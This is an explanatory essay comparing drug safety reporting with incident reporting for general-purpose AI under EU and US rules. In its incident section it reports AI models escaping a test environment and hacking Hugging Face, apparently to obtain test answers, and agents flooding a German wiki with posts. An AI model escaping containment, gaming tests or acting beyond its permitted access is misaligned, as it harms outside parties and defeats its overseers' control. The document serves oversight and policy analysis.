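# Drug Safety Reporting as a Model for Monitoring General-Purpose AI After Release

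## How medicines are monitored after approval, and what is now asked of AI providers

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, mostly after a regulator has approved them for sale. Its oldest source of information, which remains central, is the spontaneous report, an unsolicited message to a company or authority from somebody who suspects that a product has caused harm. Regulators have collected these reports since the 1960s. The reports are patchy and often wrong about the cause, so much of the discipline consists of methods for drawing usable conclusions from them. Since 2021 researchers have proposed a similar approach for artificial intelligence, first for hospital software and later for general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots, coding tools and automated agents. European Union law now requires the companies behind the most capable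 of these models to keep assessing the models' risks after release.

Drug safety specialists distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. An adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it, so a heart attack the day after a vaccination counts. An adverse reaction is a harm that someone at least suspects the product caused. Reporting systems collect both before anyone sorts one from the other.

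### Why approval trials miss rare harms

If a medicine causes liver failure in each patient independently with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* trial patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5%, the usual limit for calling a result surprising, and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has an event, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

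Even if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial programme develops liver failure, the medicine could still cause it in 1 in 1,000 patients, which would mean a thousand cases if a million people took it. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients, a programme of that size has roughly a 74% chance of seeing no cases. Even one case of liver failure would prove little, since people also develop it for other reasons.

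Studies done before a medicine is approved generally include no more than 3,000 patients, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on 200 medicines approved between 2000 and 2010, which found a median of 1,708 patients, or 438 for medicines against rare diseases. By the rule of three, a side effect that did not appear in 1,708 patients could still affect up to about 1 in 570, and one that did not appear in 438 could affect up to about 1 in 146. Bouwman and colleagues then looked at medicines approved in the EU from 2011 to 2023. Among those for long-term use, the share tested in fewer patients before approval than guidelines recommend had risen from 20% to 46%.

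The rule also overstates what a trial can detect, because it assumes that later patients resemble the ones in the study, and they usually do not. Trials tend to leave out the very old, the very young and people with several illnesses or several prescriptions. A harm that takes three years to develop will also not show up in a one-year trial of any size. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, concluded that too few patients were studied before marketing to evaluate the safety of medicines for long-term use, and that study had to continue after approval.

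The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test a model before release. If 3,000 test conversations produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean ten thousand dangerous answers a day at ten million daily conversations. Developers can run far more tests than drug companies can recruit patients, so sample size is a smaller problem than whether the tests resemble real use. If they don't, even a million clean tests are weak evidence about the real rate. Test prompts are not a random sample of what users will type, and customers will connect the model to tools and data that the testers never saw.

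### From thalidomide to the present databases

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness in the late 1950s. It caused severe limb malformations in thousands of children before its makers withdrew it in 1961. Individual physicians noticed the pattern, but no authority had a system for collecting such observations. The first national systems followed within a few years. *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* (Aldossari, Alshalaan and colleagues, 2025) names those of the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark as the earliest. The British scheme, the Yellow Card, dates from 1964. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme to pool national reports, and a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, took over its operation a decade later.

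All of these systems collect reports in one place, because a doctor who sees one odd case cannot tell coincidence from cause. An office that receives reports of the same odd case from ten towns has something to investigate, even if nobody predicted the harm. But the office never learns how many cases went unreported (under-reporting), and the reports alone don't show how many people took the medicine or how much they took (exposure), so it cannot calculate from them how often the harm occurs.

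Drug safety databases now hold very large numbers of reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted the reports in four of the main databases as of 31 December 2025. The European Medicines Agency gives the size of the European database in its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

| Database | Who runs it | Coverage | Size |
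|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for WHO | Medicines and vaccines, more than 160 countries | 42.4 million reports |
| EudraVigilance | European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Medicines and vaccines authorised or under trial in the European Economic Area | Over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases |
| FAERS | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Mainly medicines | 26.3 million reports |
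| VAERS | FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Vaccines | 2.7 million reports |
| JADER | Japan's medicines agency | Medicines, Japan | 0.9 million reports |

Adding these figures together would count some cases more than once. EudraVigilance counts every follow-up message on a case as a further report. VigiBase takes in reports from the national systems, and after removing duplicates, Panajotovikj and Mestres found more than half of FAERS and more than half of VAERS in it. On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved the FAERS data into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also displays VAERS data. VAERS still has its own website and reporting rules, according to the Association of Immunization Managers. The FDA says the old arrangement had seven databases, handled about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million a year to run. That is about six dollars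 a report, a useful figure for budgeting a similar system for AI, though it covers the databases and not the experts who investigate the reports.

The mix of people who file reports varies widely between systems. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, consumers send 53% of the reports in FAERS and physicians 25%, while in JADER physicians send 70% and consumers 7%. A single event can also account for much of a system's data, as in VAERS, where 58% of all reports concern COVID-19 vaccines. Panajotovikj and Mestres warn that such contrasts reflect differences in the reporting systems, not in how dangerous the products are. The same warning applies equally to any count of AI incidents.

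### The route of one report

Suppose a patient in Denmark develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new migraine medicine. The doctor only needs to suspect the medicine to report the reaction. The report form has fields for the patient's age and sex, the reaction with its dates and outcome, the suspected medicine with its dose and batch number, any other medicines, and the reporter's profession.

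The form goes to the national authority, which checks it and turns the free text into standard terms. "Yellow eyes and skin" becomes "jaundice" in MedDRA, the medical dictionary that regulators share, so that a computer can match it with cases from Portugal or Japan. The authority then sends the case to EudraVigilance in an international electronic format, by a legal deadline that is shorter for serious harms. If the doctor had told the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer would have had to send it. If the doctor tells both, the database holds the case twice. Such duplicates are common. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed them from FAERS by matching drug, event, dates, age and sex, which cut it from 26.3 to 20.3 million reports. When the patient's liver tests come back, a follow-up report is added to the first. The case also goes from EudraVigilance to VigiBase, through a regular transfer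 that EMA has run since 2017.

The report joins millions of others in the database and is useful mainly when analysed alongside them. Analysts look for disproportionality, which in this case means that jaundice is reported with this medicine more often than reports about other medicines would lead them to expect. If they find it, they may have a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and deserves investigation. Specialists then make a causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely it is that the medicine caused the harm. They may also use active surveillance, which means searching for further cases in a defined population, such as everyone in a set of hospital records, rather than waiting for reports.

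Few potential signals reach EMA's risk assessment committee. In 2025, EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports on authorised medicines. EMA's team reviewed 1,201 potential signals that year, and the committee considered 60 confirmed ones, including some from national authorities. About 85% of the 60 were based partly on EudraVigilance data, which is fair evidence that voluntary reports, despite their faults, still play a large part in detecting safety problems.

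### What EU law asks of AI providers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and place them on the market. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and others can build it into many different products. Providers have heavier duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act applies this term to the most capable models, which could significantly affect the EU market through their reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

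In practice, whether an AI model is covered by these rules depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. The default threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the regulator may also consider other measures, including the size of the training data, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Drug regulators have no equivalent threshold, and every new medicine comes under pharmacovigilance from its first day on sale.

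Providers of models with systemic risk can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 (the Code). Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply.

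Signatories to the Code commit to post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing information about a model once it is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, this information must cover the model's capabilities, its tendencies, what its surroundings allow it to do, and its effects. The provider uses the results to judge whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether to update the safety report it has filed with the AI Office. A provider that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model inside those products. Separate provisions govern serious incidents, the Act's term for events in which AI leads directly or indirectly to listed grave harms such as a death. A provider may also have to re-examine its whole safety framework after a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

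Measure 3.5 lists eleven examples of monitoring methods without grouping them. A drug safety specialist would want to know whether each method relies on people submitting reports or involves actively searching for problems.

| Example method in Measure 3.5 | Waits or looks | What sets it going |
|---|---|---|
| End-user feedback | Waits | A user complains |
| Reporting channels, anonymous if need be | Waits | A user, employee or bystander decides to write |
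| Incident reporting forms | Waits | Somebody recognises an incident as one |
| Bug bounties | Waits, for pay | A researcher finds a flaw and claims the reward |
| Information on breaches of the model's use restrictions and resulting incidents | Either | An outside tip, or the provider's own detection |
| Community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards | Looks | Outsiders run tests |
| Frequent dialogue with affected groups | Looks | The provider asks |
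| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Looks | The provider searches for patterns of use |
| Support for scientific study of the model | Looks | Researchers pursue a question |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Looks | The provider analyses its own records |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Looks | The provider inspects the model's working |

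Most of the methods listed involve actively looking for problems. Drug regulators began with reports and added large-scale active methods decades later. An AI provider that runs a model on its own computers can start with active methods because it processes every conversation. No drug manufacturer has had comparable access to how its products are used. The provider loses this advantage if it publishes the model's parameters for download, because copies then run on machines it cannot observe. It then has to rely mostly on public forums and voluntary reports.

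Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Models that count as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed are exempt. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the stated rules, and may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

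Signatories have to "take into account" the eleven methods but do not have to use any of them. Measure 3.5 sets no minimum number of methods and no reporting interval, and it does not require providers to record how many people used the model for each purpose. Two providers could both claim adherence even if one had a team that examines logs in detail and the other had only a feedback button and a web form.

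Monitoring under Measure 3.5 is also narrower in scope than drug safety monitoring. Pharmacovigilance covers any suspected harm from a product, even a rash. Measure 3.5 monitoring serves the assessment of systemic risks, so a chatbot's bad advice to one patient is relevant mainly as a sign of a larger problem. Signatories must consider monitoring results when they draw up their list of systemic risks, so an unforeseen harm can still be added, but only if someone at the provider notices the pattern first.

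*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the data for such monitoring into three kinds: how customers integrate and use the model, how it is used within particular applications, and its impacts and incidents. A drug specialist would call the first two kinds exposure data. Providers already hold much of the first kind. The value of an incident count depends on whether anyone outside the company can also see that data.

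### Who proposed the comparison, and what for

The comparison with drug safety came to AI through medicine. In 2021 Embi coined the word "algorithmovigilance" for the monitoring of algorithms in healthcare, and Balendran and colleagues developed the idea in 2024. To help hospitals respond better when an AI tool goes wrong, they took five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, causality assessment, and telling clinicians and patients what has been found. Their approach to causality assessment closely resembles the one used for drugs. A doctor who suspects a drug may stop it to see whether the reaction fades, and occasionally restart it to see whether the reaction returns. Balendran and colleagues propose that engineers reproduce the error and then remove components of the system one at a time to find the cause.

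They also argue that the opacity of AI does not rule out the comparison, because nobody fully understands how some widely prescribed drugs work either. This is a good point, since regulators do detect harms without knowing the mechanism. The difference in setting is a bigger difficulty. A hospital tool has a known version, an identifiable patient and usually a clinician who might notice the mistake. Regulators have mostly approved such tools in "locked" form, so the product does not change between reports. A general-purpose model has none of these safeguards by default.

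In American policy, the purpose of the comparison is instead to help governments learn enough to regulate at all. California's governor commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. They recommend a government-run system with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, mainly because regulators need not list the possible harms beforehand. They present it as a complement to controlled trials and large-scale studies, and they expect it to be fairly cheap, since a company pays only when something happens. But they also quote an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years for mandatory cyber-incident reporting in the United States.

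*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It compares eleven existing reporting systems. Four cover drugs, vaccines or medical devices, and most of the others cover aviation, road vehicles or cybersecurity. The paper uses drug safety as its example of a public database that outside researchers can search for unexpected patterns. It draws more on aviation for ways to get people to report against their own interest, since pilots who report a mishap gain some protection from penalties. The paper's agreement with the California report should not count as independent support, because Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho contributed to both.

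Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a count of incidents cannot show how large a risk is without base rates, such as how widely a model is used or how often people give it a certain type of prompt. Drug regulators know this problem well. One later proposal, *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), would partly avoid it by acting on severity instead of raw counts, so that a single grave incident would trigger a response but many slight ones would not. It would also set separate baselines by age group, because long sessions that are normal in adults may point to dependency in adolescents. Severity weighting helps set priorities but does not supply the missing base rates.

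In the American proposals, both groups value incident reports for revealing harms that nobody foresaw, but they also advise starting with a narrow set of reportable events, because vague criteria would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. A narrow set covers only harms that someone has already thought of, and neither group quite resolves this tension. Gailmard and colleagues would limit the legal duty to severe events and keep a voluntary channel open for lesser harms. Medicine similarly requires companies to report and lets patients do so voluntarily. This works in medicine because a patient with a rash usually knows which pill to suspect, but a person harmed by an AI system may not know that a model was involved.

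## Deciding which events must be reported, by whom and how fast

Drug regulators decide what must be reported separately from how fast, so they largely avoid having to choose between a short list of harms and too many trivial reports. A company must record almost every suspected reaction it hears about. How soon it must pass the report on depends on how serious the reaction is and, in some countries, whether it is new. The new AI rules mostly use seriousness to decide whether anyone has to report an event at all, so much depends on the exact wording of each definition.

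### What makes a drug report valid

A valid report has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. International guidelines require little detail for each. An age, a sex or a set of initials is enough to identify the patient. "A pharmacist in Lyon says that a woman of about 60 developed jaundice on this medicine" is therefore a valid report, but "Several people in my town felt ill on this medicine" is not, because it does not identify any single patient.

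Investigators can ask a known reporter follow-up questions, and patient details help analysts notice that two reports describe the same case. If a report lacks one of these elements, the company keeps it on file and tries to obtain what is missing.

For AI, the product is the hardest of the four to supply. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a travel app may know the app's name but not which company's model it runs on. A reporting system that rejects such complaints as incomplete would lose many useful ones, so it should accept the app's name and let the companies trace the model. The patient can also be hard to specify, since some AI harms fall on a whole group.

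### Serious, unexpected and merely suspected

"Serious" has a fixed meaning in drug safety, and it differs from "severe". A severe headache, for example, is usually not serious. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens the patient's life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or causes a birth defect. Doctors may also class an event as serious if they judge it medically important, as with a seizure that stops before the ambulance arrives. "Life-threatening" means that the patient was in danger of dying at the time, so a reaction that could have killed someone had it been worse does not qualify as life-threatening.

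A reaction is unexpected if the official product information does not describe it, or describes only a milder form. If the leaflet for the Danish patient's migraine medicine mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, liver failure would be unexpected.

In the United States, a company has 15 calendar days to report a serious, unexpected reaction to an approved drug. Other cases go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly. For individual reports on approved medicines, the EU no longer considers whether the reaction was expected. Companies there have 15 days to report any serious reaction and 90 days to report non-serious ones that occur in the EU. The duty to report begins during clinical trials, years before a drug is sold. In both the US and the EU, trial sponsors have 15 days to report a suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected,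 or seven if it was fatal or life-threatening.

A report does not require proof that the medicine caused the harm. When a doctor or patient sends in a report unprompted, the company must treat it as a suspected reaction even if the sender never mentions cause. Company physicians who disagree can add their opinion, but they still have to forward the case. Under US rules, a report is not an admission that the drug was at fault. If companies could wait for proof, they would have a strong reason not to look for it. Regulators also need several cases to compare before they can judge causation properly.

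Reporting is voluntary for patients and, in many countries, for doctors, but compulsory for companies. A company's time limit for reporting starts when anyone who works for it, even a sales representative, learns of the four elements.

### Commitment 9 of the Code

Providers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accept a similar duty under Commitment 9. They must send the AI Office a first report within two days if their model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The duty applies even if the model's role was indirect or only suspected, but the provider must suspect it "with reasonable likelihood", a somewhat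 higher bar than the one for drugs.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the provider's response. Providers may submit it with items marked as unknown. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware "of the involvement of their model in the incident", which is a weaker rule than the one for drugs. Suppose a family complains in March that a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide, and the provider finishes examining the conversation logs in June. A drug company's 15 days would have started in March. The AI provider could argue that its deadline runs from June, although its duty to report on suspicion points to an earlier date. Such rules should count the deadline from the day the complaint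 arrives.

The Code also fits awkwardly with the law behind it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which are not on that list, but its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions. A provider could therefore argue that it does not have to report a breach that causes none of the listed harms.

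Commitment 9 binds the developer of the model, but the business that built a product on the model will often hear of the harm first. Signatories must therefore tell users and these businesses about any direct channels for reporting incidents. They must also look for incidents in news reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Drug companies have a narrower duty to search online, mainly on the websites and pages they run.

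### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which include certain products used in border control and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 73* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The limit is 15 days in general, ten for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, they must report as soon as they suspect a link. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission said in draft guidance on the article that an indirect link is enough.

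Two details would be worth copying into rules for general-purpose models. The reporting deadline can run from when the deployer, the organisation using the system, learns of the incident. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Drug regulators rarely need this second rule because pills from the same batch stay the same, but an AI provider can replace a faulty model overnight.

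On the natural reading, Article 73 is in force but will have no systems to apply to until December 2027. Under *Article 113* of the Act, as amended in July 2026, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed parts. Those parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems in listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

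### The American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report any "critical safety incident", a term all three define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides the definition into four categories, three of which require actual harm. The mildest of these three requires bodily injury, while another requires the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

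The remaining category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours.

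| Rules | Who must report | Which events | Causal link needed | First report due | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, medicines on sale | Company | Any suspected reaction | Suspicion | 15 days if serious, 90 if not | Trial rules apply |
| US, medicines on sale | Company | Any adverse event it learns of from a spontaneous report | None | 15 days if serious and unexpected, otherwise in periodic reports | Trial rules apply |
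| Drug trials, EU and US | Trial sponsor | Serious, unexpected reactions | Reasonable possibility | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 | Covered |
| Commitment 9 of the Code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | Suspicion with reasonable likelihood | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | Disputed |
| Article 73 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Reasonable likelihood, or suspicion if someone died | 2, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | Only tests in real-world conditions |
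| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | Harm must result, except for deception of the developer | California 15 days or 24 hours, New York 72 hours | Not excluded |

None of the AI rules includes a test of whether an event was expected. They could include one, because providers already file safety reports describing the risks they have identified, and these reports could serve the same purpose as the drug leaflet. A type of event not described in the safety report would then go to the regulator quickly, even if nobody was badly hurt.

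### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models in a closed environment, with certain safeguards switched off for the test. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to get the test answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports that no customer data was stolen. It classes the event as an incident rather than a hazard because the models' malfunction led directly to the attack.

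A rule modelled on drug trials would almost certainly have required this event to be reported. The reporter, the victim, the product and the harm were all known, and nobody expected the models to attack an outside company. Whether the harm was serious is debatable, but the drug criteria leave room for expert judgement in such cases. The event also happened during testing, and drug sponsors have to report even at that stage.

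The breach fits the Code's five-day category for cyberattacks, but the case for reporting it is much weaker under the Act's own definition. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is hard to describe as critical infrastructure. The best argument would be that the breach caused serious harm to property, which depends on what it cost Hugging Face, or that it violated data protection law, which is harder to show if no customer data left the company's systems.

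Even if the harm qualifies, the Act may not apply to the test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters adds that the gap is structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

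In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take the opposite view, that this incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. The texts offer several arguments for this view, some stronger than others.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned exercise to gather data outside the laboratory. The models attacked a real company, but their escape does not fit that definition well.

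Another argument concerns when testing ends. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the exemption covers only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. The exemption might therefore no longer have applied if OpenAI's staff were already using the model for ordinary work, though this argument would not apply if the model was still only being tested.

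Which models were involved matters more. Arnold and Llerena identify GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, further tests of it were not "prior to" its release, and the exemption would not cover its part in the attack. OpenAI has said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. Even a supporting role by GPT-5.6 Sol may be enough to require a report, since the duty extends to indirect causes.

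The Code's recitals also commit signatories to managing risks during development, before release. That supports a broad reading of their promises, but a voluntary code cannot extend the reach of the Act. Küsters has the stronger argument on the wording for the unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident, so this legal question has not yet determined whether the regulator learns of an incident, but it could well do so with a less forthcoming company. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers still dispute how far the Act covers testing, even as the AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about such incidents.

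Article 73 did not cover the models, because they were not high-risk systems on the market and the article did not yet apply to anything in July 2026.

For the state laws, Arnold and Llerena find that the three categories requiring harm do not apply. They then examine the conditions of the deception category. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but this may not count as deception unless they tried to hide it, which is unclear. The condition about tests is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the exercise to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the event materially increased catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Because all the conditions must be met, OpenAI arguably did not have to report the event.

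Later events have not made the European threshold clearer. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki, which its agents had occupied for two months and filled with roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web notes that nobody has shown measurable harm, and neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said which provision the report falls under. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI filed no formal report of a security incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If one company's practice varies this much, the number of formal reports will be a poor guide to how often incidents occur.

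### A narrow or a wide threshold

A narrow threshold keeps the number of reports small, but the events that meet it are the ones a government is most likely to hear about anyway. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials do not need a reporting law to learn of a disaster that kills 50 people. The state definitions are also flawed because someone has to investigate to know whether a model deceived its developer or whether catastrophic risk has materially risen, and the report was supposed to start that investigation. A developer that has not yet investigated can honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

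Smaller events can also be early signs of larger ones. Before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that they were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI had been required to report escapes that harmed nobody, someone outside the company might have asked about them, though OpenAI could not have reported the signs it missed.

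*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes the Code as close to a two-tier system, with formal reports for serious incidents and tracking for near misses. But no deadline requires providers to tell the AI Office about a near miss on its own. Commitment 9 covers near-miss data only when they help explain an incident that has already happened, so it does not serve the same purpose as aviation's separate near-miss systems.

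Drug safety also shows the burden of a wide reporting threshold. In November 2017 the EU began requiring companies to send non-serious reactions to EudraVigilance as well, and reports rose from about 1.5 million in 2017 to about 2 million in 2018. In 2025 EMA's committee considered only one confirmed signal for roughly every 30,000 reports received. American regulators have long been willing to excuse companies from submitting individual forms for reactions that are both non-serious and already on the label.

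An AI system could reach such volumes quickly. If a model handles ten million conversations a day and one in 10,000 leads to a complaint, the receiver would get 365,000 complaints a year. At the FDA's six dollars a report, running the database would cost about $2.2 million a year. Spending ten minutes reading each complaint would take about 35 full-time staff, most of whom would be handling minor problems such as rude answers and wrong train times.

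Software can do some of that sorting, but the better remedy is to make only some reports urgent, as drug regulators do. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar approach, in which reporting would depend on whether an event is likely to change what governments know about the risks. This resembles the expectedness test used in drug safety reporting. Because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, Arnold and Llerena think the requirement could cover many more events, with the narrow definitions kept for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let many incidents wait for periodic reports, and let companies combine and anonymise some of them.

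A workable rule for general-purpose models could require a short notice within days whenever a model causes one of the listed grave harms, or gets past its developer's controls and affects an outsider's systems. The second trigger should apply even if the model is not on the market or no one can yet put a price on the damage. Contained escapes and other near misses could be reported in a quarterly count, along with how much testing and use produced them. The public would remain free to report anything. The rule would have covered the German wiki case, and it would have covered the Hugging Face incident without any argument about deception or property damage.

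The broader the duty to report, the more it depends on companies not regretting that they reported. Laseter, in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave both government and industry less informed. Under the Code, as under the American drug rules, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Hennis thinks this helps to explain why OpenAI reported an event that may have fallen below the legal threshold. The protection is modest, since the company can still be fined. But when reporting is purely voluntary, Arnold and Llerena observe, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A legal duty narrows that gap only if the penalty for not reporting is high. In the EU, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or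 €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for events that the provider clearly had to report.

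## Collecting reports that can be compared

Ten reports of the same harm are useful only if somebody notices that they match. Drug regulators rely on a shared electronic form and dictionary of adverse events, strict rules for naming products, and software that finds duplicates. AI incident reporting has several rival forms and dictionaries, and hardly anyone has settled on how to name the product or recognise a duplicate.

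### What makes drug reports alike

The standard form is E2B, named after a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, a body where regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules. An E2B report is a file with a separate field for each fact. The sender labels each medicine as suspected, as interacting with another, or as merely taken at the same time. The report keeps the same case number in every database and in later updates. If a fact is missing, the sender can record whether nobody asked for it or the reporter was asked but did not know.

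Drug safety coders use a dictionary called MedDRA. If a patient writes, "I've felt queasy ever since I started these tablets," a coder searches MedDRA's more than 80,000 entry terms and picks "feeling queasy". That entry belongs to the preferred term "nausea", the level at which analysts usually count. The broader levels above it are "nausea and vomiting symptoms", "gastrointestinal signs and symptoms" and "gastrointestinal disorders", the last of which is one of 27 top-level classes. The report keeps the patient's own sentence, so a later reader can check or redo the coding.

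Coders may not infer a diagnosis from the findings in a report. If a doctor reports stomach pain and raised pancreatic enzymes, the coder enters those two findings rather than "pancreatitis". This keeps guesses out of the data but splits one illness across several terms, so MedDRA also has predefined groups of terms for problems such as liver injury. Its editors publish a new version twice a year, and they flag outdated entry terms instead of deleting them so that old reports remain readable.

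For most medicines, the brand name or active ingredient identifies the product well enough. Biological medicines, which are made in living cells, can vary slightly from batch to batch, so EU law calls for reports about them to include both the brand name and the batch number. A formula can also change under the same brand name, as happened in 1998 when the maker of Eprex, a biological medicine for anaemia, changed its stabiliser. Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed antibodies that stopped them from making red blood cells. Investigators linked the cases to the new formula, though they disagreed about the mechanism.

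Besides doctors who report to both company and regulator, companies create duplicates when several of them report the same case because the patient took all their products. Left in the database, duplicates make one patient look like a cluster. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre looks for them by scoring pairs of reports. In simplified form, each field on which two reports agree adds

log₂ [P(agreement if same case) / P(agreement if different cases)]

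to the score, and each disagreement lowers it. Two unrelated reports agree on the patient's sex about half the time, so that match adds only about 1 point. If unrelated reports share a date of birth once in 20,000 pairs, that match adds about 14. A person then checks the high-scoring pairs. The method can go wrong when a clinic vaccinates a whole school class on one day, because the pupils' reports agree on nearly everything and still describe different children.

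### Identifying the AI system and keeping the transcript

Like Eprex, a general-purpose AI model can change while its name stays the same. Even in medicine, where regulators have mostly approved fixed versions, updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis that found that 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. A report that gives only a chatbot's brand name may therefore be as hard to use as one that gives only "Eprex".

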